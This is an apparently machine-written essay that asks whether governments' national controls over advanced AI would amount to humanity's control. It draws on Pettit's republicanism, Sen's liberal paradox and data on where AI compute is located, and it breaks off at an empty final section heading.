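# Whether the sum of national controls over advanced AI amounts to humanity's control

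## What national control and humanity's control mean

National control of artificial intelligence (AI) is a government's ability to decide, and to enforce, how people build and use AI on its territory. Many governments are trying to get it. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) report in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that by 2021 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, had recorded more than 700 national AI policy initiatives from 60 countries and territories. Whether humanity as a whole would control advanced AI if every government had this control on its own territory is a question for political philosophy and international law. The answer depends on what it takes to control something and on what it would mean for humanity, which has no government, to do so. One reason to say yes is that nearly everyone lives under some government.

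Suppose every government has AI laws that work. A company in one country finishes a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models in existence. It asks permission to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with a copy run it. The regulator orders tests, hears objections from residents, makes the company liable for damage at home, and approves. Within a year, firms across the world have cancelled their bookkeeping contracts with a second country, where that trade employed hundreds of thousands of people. In a third country, intruders use the model to find holes in hospitals' software. Both countries' governments can ban the model at home and enforce the ban, but they cannot recall the copies or make foreign clients come back. No law failed, and human beings made every decision. The company and its regulator controlled the decision to publish,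 but it is much less clear that humanity did.

### The tools of national control

Governments have five main tools. Licensing requires developers to get a permit before they train or release a model. Testing lets officials find out for themselves what a model can do. Liability lets people who suffer damage sue, which gives companies a reason to take care. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent German ruling on Google's AI summaries, which held that a company that designs, trains and runs a system is liable for damage from new statements the system generates. The fourth tool is control of compute, the chips and data centres that developers need to train and run models. Compute is physical, so inspectors can count it and customs officers can stop it. Finally, governments decide how their own armies, police and tax offices use AI. American federal agencies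 reported about 1,200 actual or possible uses in 2022, according to government auditors quoted in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024).

The main jurisdictions rely on different tools. The European Union regulates products and their makers. Its AI Act makes human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk systems, although an amendment in force since July 2026 delayed the duties for these systems until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Since August 2026 the European Commission can also evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market. China uses something close to a licence. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require public services that can sway opinion to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. The Chinese state also uses AI heavily itself, and Srivastava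 and Bullock cite its surveillance of the Uyghurs as the clearest case. The United States limits its main rival's access to compute through export controls on advanced chips. Countries without leading developers try to own the infrastructure instead. India has announced that it must have its own "sovereign AI", and a French government commission warned in 2024 that weak control of the technology means one-way dependence on other countries.

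National control, as used here, requires both the ability to see where compute goes and the legal power to act on that information. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for an international system able to pause AI development, distinguishes the two. A government that relies on voluntary disclosure may see where compute goes but has no legal power to act on it, and a statute is not enough if nobody can check compliance. In the imagined world above, every government has both. That is a generous assumption, and it still leaves open whether humanity has control.

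### What control is

Philip Pettit, a political philosopher at Princeton, divides control into influence and direction in *Democratic influence*, a chapter of *On the People's Terms* (2012). To control a process is to have an effect on it and to use that effect to push it a certain way. This is stricter than the ordinary sense, in which a person has some control over a thing if what they do makes a difference to it. Ingham (2015), in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, retells Pettit's example. Someone waving their arms in the middle of a junction has a great deal of influence on the traffic, but the result is chaos. A police officer who makes similar movements in the same spot gets the cars to flow in a pattern, so only the officer controls the traffic.

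When the controller is a whole people, Pettit adds conditions. Citizens must share equally in influence over the state, and that influence must be effective and not depend on anybody's goodwill. It must also push the state in a direction that is equally acceptable to all of them. Pettit applies this last condition only to people willing to live with others on equal terms, since no direction would satisfy a zealot who wants privileges.

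Ingham doubts that Pettit's own model of democracy delivers so much, and the objection shows how easily people can influence a decision without directing it. In Pettit's model, a government may do anything that breaks no norm which everyone accepts. Ingham's counterexample has two citizens and three options, and it also applies to a decision about a finished AI model. The government can *keep* the model in the laboratory, *rent* access to customers or *publish* it. It likes *publish* best, then *rent*, then *keep*. At first the two citizens share a norm that rules out *publish*, so the government chooses *rent*. One of them, Ana, finds this unacceptable because she also holds a stricter norm that permits only *keep*. She then drops both norms and adopts another that permits only *rent*, which is what the government is already doing. But the norm against publishing was binding because both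 citizens held it, and Ana no longer does. The only norm they still share permits all three options, so the government publishes the model.

Ana's change of mind decided the outcome, but it produced the option she had rejected before and still rejects. She had influence over the policy without directing it, in a system built to give citizens control. Ingham then proves a general result, similar in structure to Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting. Under Pettit's model, either the government sometimes responds in this perverse way, or a single citizen's views determine policy as a dictator's would. The proof covers one model of popular control and doesn't rule out others, but it shows that people don't necessarily have control just because their opinions have effects.

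Philosophers have asked the narrower question of what it takes for a person to remain in control of a system that acts by itself. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions, which *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) restates for AI agents. The *tracking* condition requires that the system would have acted differently if the relevant reasons of the relevant people had been different. The *tracing* condition requires that at least one human involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it.

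The published model meets both conditions if it does what its makers and their regulator had reason to want, and if an engineer and an official each understand it and answer for it. The bookkeepers abroad also have reasons, but the model and its release would have been the same even if those reasons had been stronger. As Baum and colleagues point out, the framework doesn't specify whose reasons a system should track, or which ones. A system can therefore be under human control in this sense while almost all humans have no control over it.

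Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and whoever is in control must also be able to reset those goals later. They treat control as relative to who has it and at what level, so a ministry can control its programme while the country does not control its future. Together with Pettit's two elements, this gives a working definition. A person or group controls a matter to the extent that they can influence it, their influence moves it in a direction they have set, and they can change that direction later.

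### Three readings of humanity's control

"Humanity controls AI" can mean several things, and the weakest is *control by some humans*: humans, whoever they are, decide what AI does, and AI systems do not. National controls satisfy this almost by definition. If every government can decide and enforce how AI is built and used on its territory, then people are deciding, because governments consist of people. The exception is that a government could hand its decisions to AI. Chin and colleagues mention an American major general who consulted ChatGPT on leadership decisions that affected thousands of soldiers. Taking advice falls short of giving up the decision, but a state that did give up its decisions would lose even this minimal kind of control while keeping its AI laws. Erman and Furendal (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, distinguish the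 governance *of* AI from governance *by* AI.

Control by some humans matters a great deal to anyone who fears that AI systems will escape human direction. But it is a very weak standard for *humanity's* control, because a single dictator who ruled the world and every AI system in it would meet it.

On a more demanding reading, *a say for everyone*, every person shares in control over the AI that shapes their life, through some institution that answers to them. That institution could be their own state, as Pettit favours, provided that states answer to their peoples and do not dominate one another. Erman and Furendal argue that much writing on AI governance looks only at whether outcomes are good or bad and overlooks procedure, and that legitimate global governance of AI needs at least a democratic minimum. If the published model had made the bookkeepers richer, they would have no complaint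 about the result, but they would still have had no part in a decision that remade their working lives.

People disagree about who is owed a say in a decision. Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* explains the two leading principles. The affected-interests principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects, while the subjection principle gives one only to those whom the decision binds or coerces. The bookkeepers qualify under the affected-interests principle but probably not under the subjection principle, because the foreign regulator gave them no orders.

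People could also have a say at many points in the development of an AI system. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) identify choices at every stage that call for collective input: whether to build the system for a given use, what data to collect, how to label the data, which design to use and what to train the system to aim at. They observe that a small number of people currently make most of these choices centrally. A regulator who rules on the release of a finished model acts after nearly all of these choices have been made.

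The strongest reading is *joint control*, in which people together can choose between worldwide outcomes of AI and change course. A say for everyone does not guarantee joint control. If nearly 200 fair democracies each voted on their own AI policy, every voter would have a say through an institution that answers to them, at least over what happens at home. The total amount of AI in the world and the speed at which it arrives would then depend on all those votes combined. Since no ballot would offer a choice between totals, voters in every country could dislike the result and have no means to choose another. National controls might still add up to joint control, or to a say for everyone, if further conditions hold. They lead almost automatically to control by some humans, so the serious disagreement is about the two more demanding readings.

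### Whether humanity can control anything

One objection to joint control, apart from any question about states, is that giving direction takes an agent, and humanity does not seem to be one. Wringe's *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* reviews the leading accounts of group agency. Peter French holds that a group can act only if it has a corporate decision structure, as a company does, and Margaret Gilbert holds that its members must be ready to act jointly, but the world's population meets neither condition.

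Collins argues in *Abilities and Obligations* that humanity cannot make decisions. If every human being decided to halt climate change, Collins would count billions of decisions with the same content but no decision by humanity, because each person had the final say over only their own. A majority's decision would not be the group's decision either, unless the group already had a rule that majorities decide. Persuasion would not change this, because the people persuaded still decide for themselves.

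Collins nevertheless holds that humanity has *abilities*, such as the ability to make the Earth uninhabitable, which no individual has. A group has such an ability when its members, each doing what they are able to do, would bring about the outcome robustly and not by luck. Fifty random philosophers who each throw a dart at the bull's-eye do not have the ability to produce fifty hits, even if they once do so by luck. Together with Pettit's distinction, this describes humanity's position with AI rather well. The people who build models, pay for them and supply their data have an enormous combined influence on what AI becomes, but they have no way to direct that influence as a group.

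If the objection is right, it rules out joint control only in the sense of a single will, a "we" that wants something and gets it. Wringe replies that a group that is not an agent may be able to become one. People who are not yet a company, for example, can become one by adopting a way of making decisions. Nothing in principle stops the world's population from organising itself like this, though Wringe leaves open whether it would be a good thing. Collins's own remark about majorities supports the same conclusion, since humanity lacks a rule in that case. So the objection applies to the institutions that exist now, and joint control has to mean a working procedure that people could build or fail to build. Bachmann and colleagues treat collective control of AI this way, borrowing from social choice theory, the study of rules that turn conflicting preferences into one decision. Such a rule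 does not require a common mind, and people can test it for faults like the one that affected Ana.

By Chin and colleagues' criteria, the procedure must set and reset goals, and run a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and intervening. It also needs enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and parts whose own goals do not conflict too much with those of the whole. Chin and colleagues say that humanity has "no defined locus of authority" and no designed control loop. Yet they count the rescue of the ozone layer as a loop that worked. People detected the thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible (CFCs), and carried out the ban, and the layer is slowly recovering. Governments did much of that work through their own laws, so national control was part of the procedure. But CFCs, a single family of industrial chemicals, were a far narrower target than AI.

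The published model fails this test in more than one way. Its regulator could detect the effects at home, but nobody was responsible for detecting them worldwide. Other countries had no institution through which they could take part in the decision. Once the weights were public, nobody could have taken them back, even if every country had agreed to do so.

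## The argument that national controls add up

The best case for relying on national controls starts from an ideal world in which every people governs itself and no state has power over another. Everyone would then share in control of AI through their own government. *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (Pettit, 2016) works out what such a world would require. The paper is about global justice in general, but its argument covers AI policy because that is one of the things governments decide.

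Pettit assumes that the world will stay divided into states. A government that dissolved itself would only let another state take over its territory, so each state has reason to remain in the order they all maintain together. Pettit leaves open whether a world state, or a world without states, would serve freedom better. If neither is possible, freedom requires that everyone belong to at least one free people, and that these peoples be free in their dealings with one another and with other powerful bodies.

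### Free peoples

In Pettit's usage, a people is the body of individuals whom a state rules and in whose name it claims to speak. They need not share a language, a religion or an ancestry. Able-minded adults who live more or less permanently in a state's territory count as its citizens. Peoples and states therefore always come in pairs, and in a world covered by states, belonging to a people is almost automatic, though belonging to a *free* people is much harder.

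The republican tradition, which runs from ancient Rome to revolutionary America, holds that a person is free in a choice only if that person controls any power others have to interfere in it. Someone with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind. Interference can mean taking an option away, attaching a penalty to it, or lying about it. Nobody can be free to do everything, since that would include pushing other people around. A free person needs protection in the *basic liberties*, which are choices everyone can make at the same time, such as what to say, whom to associate with and what work to do.

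Pettit proposes the *eyeball test* to judge whether people have enough protection. They pass if, by the strictest standards of their own society, they can look others in the eye without reason for fear or deference. An employee probably fails if their manager can use an AI monitor to read every private message and can dismiss anyone for what it finds.

A benevolent despot could ensure that everybody passes this test by banning such monitors, licensing AI systems with care and giving every village a good AI doctor. The subjects would have nothing to fear from employers or neighbours, but the despot would not be obliged to continue these policies. Pettit calls this *public* domination, as opposed to the *private* domination that people suffer at one another's hands. Good AI policy is therefore not enough for freedom, even if it is exactly what people would have chosen.

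Citizens avoid public domination if the state acts on terms that they impose on it together. Pettit bases these terms on shared norms, as in the model that Ingham criticises. The norms emerge from long public argument, and might include equality before the law or freedom of speech. Officials who propose something that breaks them face opposition and dismissal. The terms can't be the will of each citizen, because citizens disagree, or simply the will of the majority, because a permanent ethnic or religious minority would then live under an alien will.

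The *tough-luck test* shows whether this works. Every government sometimes decides against some of its citizens, for example by building a prison in their neighbourhood or taxing their line of business. If they have good reason to see the decision as bad luck, and no reason to see a hostile or partial will behind it, the state does not dominate them. A decision to put a noisy data centre beside a town passes the test if the site was chosen under rules that the town's residents helped to impose, but fails if the site was chosen because the national government did not have to consider the town's interests.

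The argument then moves from governments to individuals. Pettit holds that a state is an agent in a fairly full sense: it pursues goals, forms judgements, and makes promises that others can hold it to. Citizens who control such an agent can regard its laws and treaties as their own acts. If a government under popular control licenses a frontier model, its people have licensed it. And if every human being belongs to such a people, everyone has a part in some government's decisions about AI. But each person has a part in only one government's decisions, and none in those of nearly 200 others.

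Outsiders could still undo all this. A stronger state can threaten invasion or sanctions, or shut a country out of international forums. A multinational company can threaten to leave a country unless its government weakens regulations. Pettit thinks the domination of a corporate body, such as a state, is bad only because it harms citizens, who control little if their government must obey someone else. Limits that a state has accepted for itself, for instance by treaty, do not count as domination. Pressure that no agent exerts, such as competition, does not count either, and critics consider this exclusion a serious gap.

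The *straight-talk test* for relations between peoples is that their representatives may bargain hard, but none should have to beg or be entitled to give orders. A minister fails the test by quietly dropping a clause from an AI bill for fear that a foreign supplier will cut off the country's hospitals, even if the supplier has never made a threat.

### What a people may decide alone

What Pettit calls a people's *sovereign liberties* are the choices that every people can make at the same time without harming the rest. Just as a person's freedom does not include injuring others, these liberties do not include military, economic or diplomatic interference with other peoples, except perhaps in retaliation for an earlier offence. They also exclude the one-sided exploitation of shared resources, such as fish stocks, and one-sided contributions to global harms, such as climate change or the spread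 of antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

Some decisions about AI fall well inside these limits. One country can put AI tutors in its schools and another can keep them out without interfering with each other. Publishing the weights of a model that intruders can use to attack foreign hospitals is much closer to breeding resistant bacteria. In *You Can't Tell Me What to Do!*, Scherz reaches a similar limit by asking when states ought to comply with international institutions. People have a right to decide alone about matters that affect only themselves, and states have a similar right. But what a state does nearly always affects its own citizens, and often people elsewhere, so rather little is purely the state's own business.

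Sovereignty used to mean much more. Under the treaties of Westphalia, which shaped relations between European states from the seventeenth century, princes could do more or less as they wished within their own borders. The regulator who approved the published model had every right to do so by that standard, but by Pettit's the decision was probably not the regulator's alone to make, however well the country governed itself.

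Someone has to draw this line, and no state can draw it for all the others. Pettit expects the list of sovereign liberties to emerge from long debate and compromise among states, and he wants an international order that defines and protects them. So the best argument that national controls add up defends their sum only within limits that states have agreed on. If each government merely had firm control of its own AI, those limits would not yet exist.

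### Why many states

Pettit's account of freedom does not rule out a single democratic body in which every adult has an equal vote on AI. Christiano (2016), in *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, gives three reasons for building on states instead, at least for now.

States are still by far the most effective means of making power accountable to people. Many have developed ways of holding rulers to account over some five hundred years, and it would be reckless to discard them with little to put in their place. States also have systems of justice whose parts developed together over a long time and depend on one another. For example, a person who loses a job or a limb because of a faulty AI system needs a court, a body of tort law, an insurer, a welfare office and a police force to enforce the judgment. A state has all of these, whereas a new world agency for AI would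 have none. Democratic states can also represent their citizens abroad, so the control those citizens have at home can extend to international decisions.

Christiano describes the result as a division of labour by geography, in which institutions in each area protect the people who live there. He admits that it is highly imperfect and hardly works in some places, and he hopes for far more centralised democratic institutions in the long run. But he thinks that trying to build a world federation now, or even in the next couple of hundred years, would be self-defeating, mainly because nobody could handle the information needed to run one justly. This argument is about feasibility, so it could stop applying, though important decisions about AI will be made within those two centuries. It gives no reason to think that states should in principle be the ones to control AI.

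Accountability at home can also make a state worse at considering outsiders. David Alvarez, a critic to whom Christiano replies, argues that democracies are inherently biased towards their own citizens. There is some evidence for this. Wealthy democracies have kept farm subsidies that hurt farmers in poor countries, and have missed their own targets for development aid and carbon emissions. Christiano accepts that bias explains these failures but doubts that it is inevitable. Citizens already care about distant strangers in their own country, and concern for foreigners helped drive the protests against the Vietnam War. These examples show that voters can care about people abroad, but that care does not give people abroad any control, because on the republican view anyone who depends on another's goodwill for a benefit is still dominated, as the despot's subjects were.

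Another argument for leaving decisions to separate states is that they can experiment. Governments may agree that they must end severe poverty but reasonably disagree about how. Christiano therefore wants states to be free to stay out of an agreement that they sincerely think will fail, within limits on what counts as a good reason. Similarly, nobody yet knows whether licensing, liability or limits on compute will work best for AI, and a single world policy would leave no alternatives to compare. If one country requires permits and its neighbour relies on lawsuits, both can learn from the difference. But this only works if each experiment affects only the country that runs it and can be stopped if it fails. Publishing a model's weights meets neither condition, because it exposes everyone to the policy's effects and cannot be reversed.

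The oldest argument for having many states is that they guard against tyranny. In 1795 Immanuel Kant wrote that separate states, even as rivals, were better than a single power that had absorbed the others. He thought that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a world monarchy would become a soulless despotism and eventually collapse into anarchy. He proposed instead a federation of free states, each with a republican constitution. A single authority over the world's AI would raise the same worry, because nobody would live outside its reach. If it became tyrannical, no other government could shelter its critics, publish what it was doing or build AI systems to resist it. When power is dispersed, a would-be tyrant has to capture many governments, and people can compare their own government with others.

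Dispersed power is supposed to protect against honest mistakes as well, and here the arithmetic depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose that twenty governments each examine a dangerous model, that each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving its publication, and that their errors are independent. The chance that all twenty err is practically zero. But a single approval is enough to spread the weights everywhere, and the chance of at least one is

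1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64,

or 64 per cent. One world regulator of the same quality would make the mistake only 5 per cent of the time. If the twenty voted and the majority decided for all, the chance would be below one in a billion. The gain from voting is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. If voters are each more likely to be right than wrong, and judge independently, a majority of them is more reliable than any one, and approaches certainty as their number grows. Governments that copy one another's rules, or rely on the same company's safety tests, do not judge independently.

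Separate states have the advantage when a mistake causes harm only if every state makes it. If regulators wrongly reject a useful medical system, the world loses it only if all twenty reject it, and a single approval can show the others its benefits. Dispersed power therefore protects well against excessive caution and against tyranny confined to one country. It protects against reckless approval only if the consequences stay in the country that approved the system.

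### The five conditions

Put together, these arguments support the conclusion that national controls add up to humanity's control if five conditions hold:

1. Each government controls the AI on its own territory.
2. Its choices about AI do not spill over onto people elsewhere.
3. No state is under another's power.
4. Each people controls its own government.
5. Everyone belongs to some people.

Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. The benevolent despot can run AI policy flawlessly, harm no foreigner and take orders from nobody, but the despot's people still have no control. The country that published its model may have been a perfect democracy, but the consequences reached other countries.

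The condition against spillovers makes better sense as a ban on serious harms to which the people affected have not agreed. A ban on all spillovers would rule out even selling a model abroad, since that affects people there. Pettit limits the sovereign liberties in the same way, excluding harm to other peoples but allowing dealings with them.

Which conditions must hold depends on what humanity's control means. If it means control by some humans, governments need only control AI at home, provided that they do not hand their own decisions to AI systems. If it means that everyone has a say, more is needed. People whose government does not answer to them have no part in its decisions about AI, and people who belong to no political community have no government through which to take part. People also have no real say if another state can overrule their government.

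Whether giving everyone a say also requires that there be no spillovers depends on who is owed a say. Under the affected-interests principle it clearly does, because any serious harm abroad falls on people who had no part in the decision. Under the subjection principle, a harm that coerces nobody would not deprive its victims of a say they were owed, so they would have to object to it on some other ground.

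The conditions matter differently for joint control, in which people together choose between worldwide outcomes. A worldwide decision to stop some use of AI would be worth little if governments could not enforce it at home, or if the governments taking it did not speak for their peoples. The absence of spillovers reduces the number of outcomes that people need to choose together, because each country's choices then matter mostly to the people who live there, but it does not help anyone choose between worldwide outcomes.

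### Whether the five would be enough

If all five conditions hold, human beings decide what AI does, so control by some humans is secure. Under either principle, everyone also has a say, because the people a decision binds live under the government that makes it, and so do the people it seriously harms, except for foreigners who have agreed to the risk. The argument therefore works for these two readings, and anyone who rejects its conclusion has to deny that the conditions are met.

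Joint control does not follow so easily. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) proved that no method of turning individual rankings into a social ranking can meet four modest demands at once. His theorem concerns individual rights, but it applies equally to the rights of states. The first demand, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, is that the method must work for any combination of individual rankings. Second, it must never produce a cycle, in which one option beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first. Third, if everyone prefers one option to another, society must too (the *Pareto principle*). Fourth, at least two individuals must each be *decisive* over at least one pair of options, meaning that society ranks that pair as that individual does, whatever anyone else wants. This last demand is a very weak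 form of the right to run one's own affairs.

The problem in Sen's example, which had two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, also arises with two states and one AI system. In this version, the system is an AI judge that hears criminal cases and passes sentence. Its maker can supply only one country, so the judge can sit in cautious state A (option *a*), in eager state B (option *b*) or nowhere (option *c*).

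| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | nowhere (*c*) | in A (*a*) | in B (*b*) |
| State B | in A (*a*) | in B (*b*) | nowhere (*c*) |

The people of A believe that no machine should send a human being to prison. If one must, they would rather it sat in their own courts, where lawyers would constantly challenge it, than in B's, where they expect everyone to obey it. The people of B think AI judges are fairer than human ones. They would like to have this one, but they would rather A had it, because they consider A's courts a disgrace.

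A's right over its own territory covers the choice between *a* and *c*, and A prefers *c*, so *c* must rank above *a*. B's right covers the choice between *b* and *c*, and B prefers *b*, so *b* must rank above *c*. Both states prefer *a* to *b*, so by the Pareto principle *a* must rank above *b*. The world's ranking is then *a* above *b*, *b* above *c*, and *c* above *a*. A body choosing for the world would break a rule whichever option it picked. Picking *a* would force the judge on A, picking *c* would forbid B something on its own territory, and picking *b* would give both states an outcome they like less than *a*.

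In a world of national controls, no such body exists, and each state acts on its own. A refuses the judge and B accepts it, so the outcome is *b*, although both would have preferred *a*. Yet all five conditions hold. Each government controls AI at home and answers to its people, neither dominates the other, and no harm crosses the border.

Several authors cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy object that Sen misdescribes rights. Applied to states, their objection might be that a right over territory lets a state admit the judge or turn it away, but doesn't let it settle how the world ranks two outcomes. If so, the cycle disappears, because nobody is trying to rank anything. But the two states still end up with *b* when both prefer *a*, which is what matters for joint control.

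Another reply is to discount preferences about other people's affairs, such as each state's opinions about the other's courts. One version supposes that states will be tolerant enough not to have such preferences. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* (2004) finds that republican freedom is formally very similar to Sen's condition, and concludes that republicans can't readily escape the problem by restricting what people may prefer. Pettit's own account suggests why. Freedom has to be secure even if others turn hostile or indifferent, so it can't depend on the neighbours having tolerant preferences.

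In a stronger version, people can have any preferences, but those about other people's affairs don't count when applying the Pareto principle. The principle then no longer ranks *a* above *b*, which removes the cycle. This seems right for the AI judge. B's people wanted the judge and control their government, and A's distaste for it gives A no claim on B's courts. Joint control over every country's courts would be worse than having no such control.

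The reply fails when one country's choice really does affect the other. Suppose that the system is not a judge but an AI that designs viruses for vaccine research, and that an accident in either country could start a pandemic. A would rather nobody ran it, but trusts its own laboratories more than B's. B wants the vaccines, and also trusts A's laboratories more. The rankings and the cycle are the same as before, but nobody is meddling in anyone's private affairs. Discounting A's preference would mean ignoring people's interest in not dying.

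*Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem* (Saari and Petron 2019) offers a solution. An agent keeps the power to decide only where the choice does not impose "strong negative externalities" on others. B then loses its right to run the virus system. A can still refuse it, because a refusal puts no one in danger of a pandemic, and the ranking becomes *c*, *a*, *b*, with no cycle. This makes the second of the five conditions a limit on what states have a right to do. The paradox therefore matters little as long as that condition holds, because it mostly frustrates preferences about other people's business. When the condition fails, somebody has to judge which externalities are strong enough to cancel a state's right, and B cannot judge its own case.

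States could also trade their rights. Allan Gibbard proposed a solution of this kind in 1974, and Karni, in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, describes its essence as a system of *alienable* rights, which their holders can give up. A has good reason to give up its right to refuse the AI judge. If it insists on *c* over *a*, B will use its own right to turn *c* into *b*, which A likes least. A does better to take the judge itself, on condition that B does not. Both states then get *a* without either being forced. The bargain is still uncomfortable for A, which ends up operating a system it thinks should not exist in order to keep a less careful state from operating it.

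Such bargains also invite bluffing. Suppose that B most wants the judge in A's courts, but would rather see it nowhere than in its own. If B is honest, A can safely refuse and the outcome is *c*. If B pretends to want the judge for itself, A takes the judge to keep it out of B, and B gets its first choice by lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general theorem that Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s. With three or more possible outcomes, every rule that always picks a single winner from any combination of rankings either makes one participant a dictator or sometimes rewards a false ranking. For Pettit, a believable bluff is a form of interference, so a trade that rests on one is tainted even if both governments sign it willingly.

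Even an honest trade between states can be unfair. Christiano holds that voluntary agreement is not enough, and that fairness requires roughly equal bargaining power, or power in proportion to population and to what each side has at stake. At present a state's bargaining power often depends on its wealth. The five conditions rule out domination, but one state could still need a deal far more than the other, and the conditions don't provide for anyone to enforce it. A world that met all five would give everyone a say, but people would not have joint control unless states also had a way to make and keep fair agreements about AI.

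## Whether each government controls the AI on its own territory

The first of the five conditions is that each government can set and enforce rules for how people build and use AI on its territory. Suppose a government forbids AI systems to diagnose patients unless a doctor checks the result. To enforce this law, it needs legal power over whoever runs the system, which may be a clinic, a cloud company or a foreign developer. It also needs inspectors who can tell whether a doctor really checks the results, and physical control of the model or the chips that run it, so that officials can switch the system off if someone defies the law.

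Governments often have one of these without the others. Malaysia has full legal power over its own ports. Yet *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of AI chips being smuggled. If that happened, servers worth billions left Malaysia without appearing in its trade figures.

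Even an accurate count of chips does not show what people use them for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its compute without something like a "know your customer" scheme, which requires suppliers to identify their customers. Officials with physical control of a data centre can cut its power, but that stops the work of every other customer there, and the same model may also be running in another country.

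### Where the compute is

Most governments have little AI hardware on their territory to inspect or seize. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) surveyed nine leading public cloud companies, which have about 70 per cent of the world market, and found 132 clusters of data centres with AI chips in 33 countries. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, 24 of these countries had hardware for training models, while the other nine had only hardware for running them. Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries hosted data centres owned by their own companies, although the survey left out smaller local providers.

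Counting sites understates the concentration, because some sites are far larger than others. The United States had 26 of the 132 clusters, about a fifth, and China had 22. But Epoch AI estimates, from customs and production records, that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries combined.

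The two leading AI states also differ widely in computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a standard unit of comparison. In November 2026 that was 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Companies own most of this hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its data do not capture every owner, but a government that wants to control compute has to deal with a few American firms first.

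Many data-centre projects outside the United States have American operators. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 775 existing and planned projects in 123 other countries, worth $360 billion in total. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, which accounted for 48 per cent of the total value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share was 56 per cent by value. The paper identified a domestic operator for only 11 per cent of the total value.

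These figures are rough because the data end in 2024, investment is only a proxy for computing capacity, and projects with no identifiable operator make up 36 per cent of the value. But even if all of those projects had domestic operators, the domestic share would be only 47 per cent, about the same as the American share.

The operator's nationality matters because international law lets a state claim authority over its own nationals, including companies, wherever they act, as well as over what happens on its territory. If an American company runs a data centre in Kenya, the American and Kenyan governments can both give it orders. The United States and China have both passed laws that compel their companies to hand over data regardless of where they store it. Richardson and colleagues stress that a claim of authority does not by itself give a state control, which also depends on enforcement,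 the company's cooperation and existing agreements. The Kenyan government could withdraw permits or cut off electricity. But if the two governments gave contradictory orders, the company would have to disobey one of them, and it might have much more to lose by disobeying the United States.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can reach many of the machines remotely through cloud services, so location doesn't determine who uses them either. A hospital in a country with no AI data centres can rent time on one abroad, and foreigners may use nearly all of a huge data centre's capacity.

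### Strategies for AI sovereignty

Many governments have responded with strategies for "AI sovereignty". *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) defines these as ways to strengthen a country's capacity to make independent decisions about important AI infrastructure and its use. Governments want to protect hospitals, power grids and armies from foreign interference, keep some of the economic gains from AI, have models that work in their own languages, and gain influence over international rules. Their measures include building data centres, training national models and requiring companies to store data domestically.

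Tanner and colleagues conclude that complete sovereignty over AI is infeasible for almost any country. AI depends on layers that include minerals, energy, chips, networks, data, models and skilled people, and a few countries or companies dominate several of them. They rate China as a leader in every layer, the United States in all but physical inputs such as minerals, and European countries in all but computing hardware. But American and Chinese companies also rely on suppliers abroad, so being a leader doesn't make a country self-sufficient.

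The report recommends "managed interdependence" instead. A government should find out what it depends on in each layer, use several suppliers, and insist on technical standards that let it move its data and applications between them. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to both institutes behind the report and would benefit if governments kept buying from abroad. The institutes say that donations did not influence the findings, and the argument about supply chains doesn't depend on trusting them. Still, managed interdependence achieves less than the word "sovereignty" suggests. A health ministry that can switch between two foreign models is less likely to be cut off than one with a single supplier, but it has no part in deciding what either model can do.

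Some of the same companies now sell what Tech Policy Press calls "sovereignty as a service". Nvidia's chief executive has said that every country needs sovereign AI, and the company supplies hardware for it in countries including Denmark and Thailand. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, examined products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. It found that they increase domestic control over computing infrastructure and data, but often change how a country depends on foreign companies.

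A more modest strategy is to own just enough compute to make the law credible. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that countries pool a minimum of computing capacity, because without a fallback their rules can be ignored when they matter most. For example, a foreign supplier might threaten to withdraw from a country rather than accept its law on medical AI. If hospitals could switch to a weaker model on a shared public machine, they could carry on, and the government could enforce its law even if the supplier left. This would make it easier for the country to refuse frontier models, though it would not give the country control over them.

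### Models that run abroad and weights already downloaded

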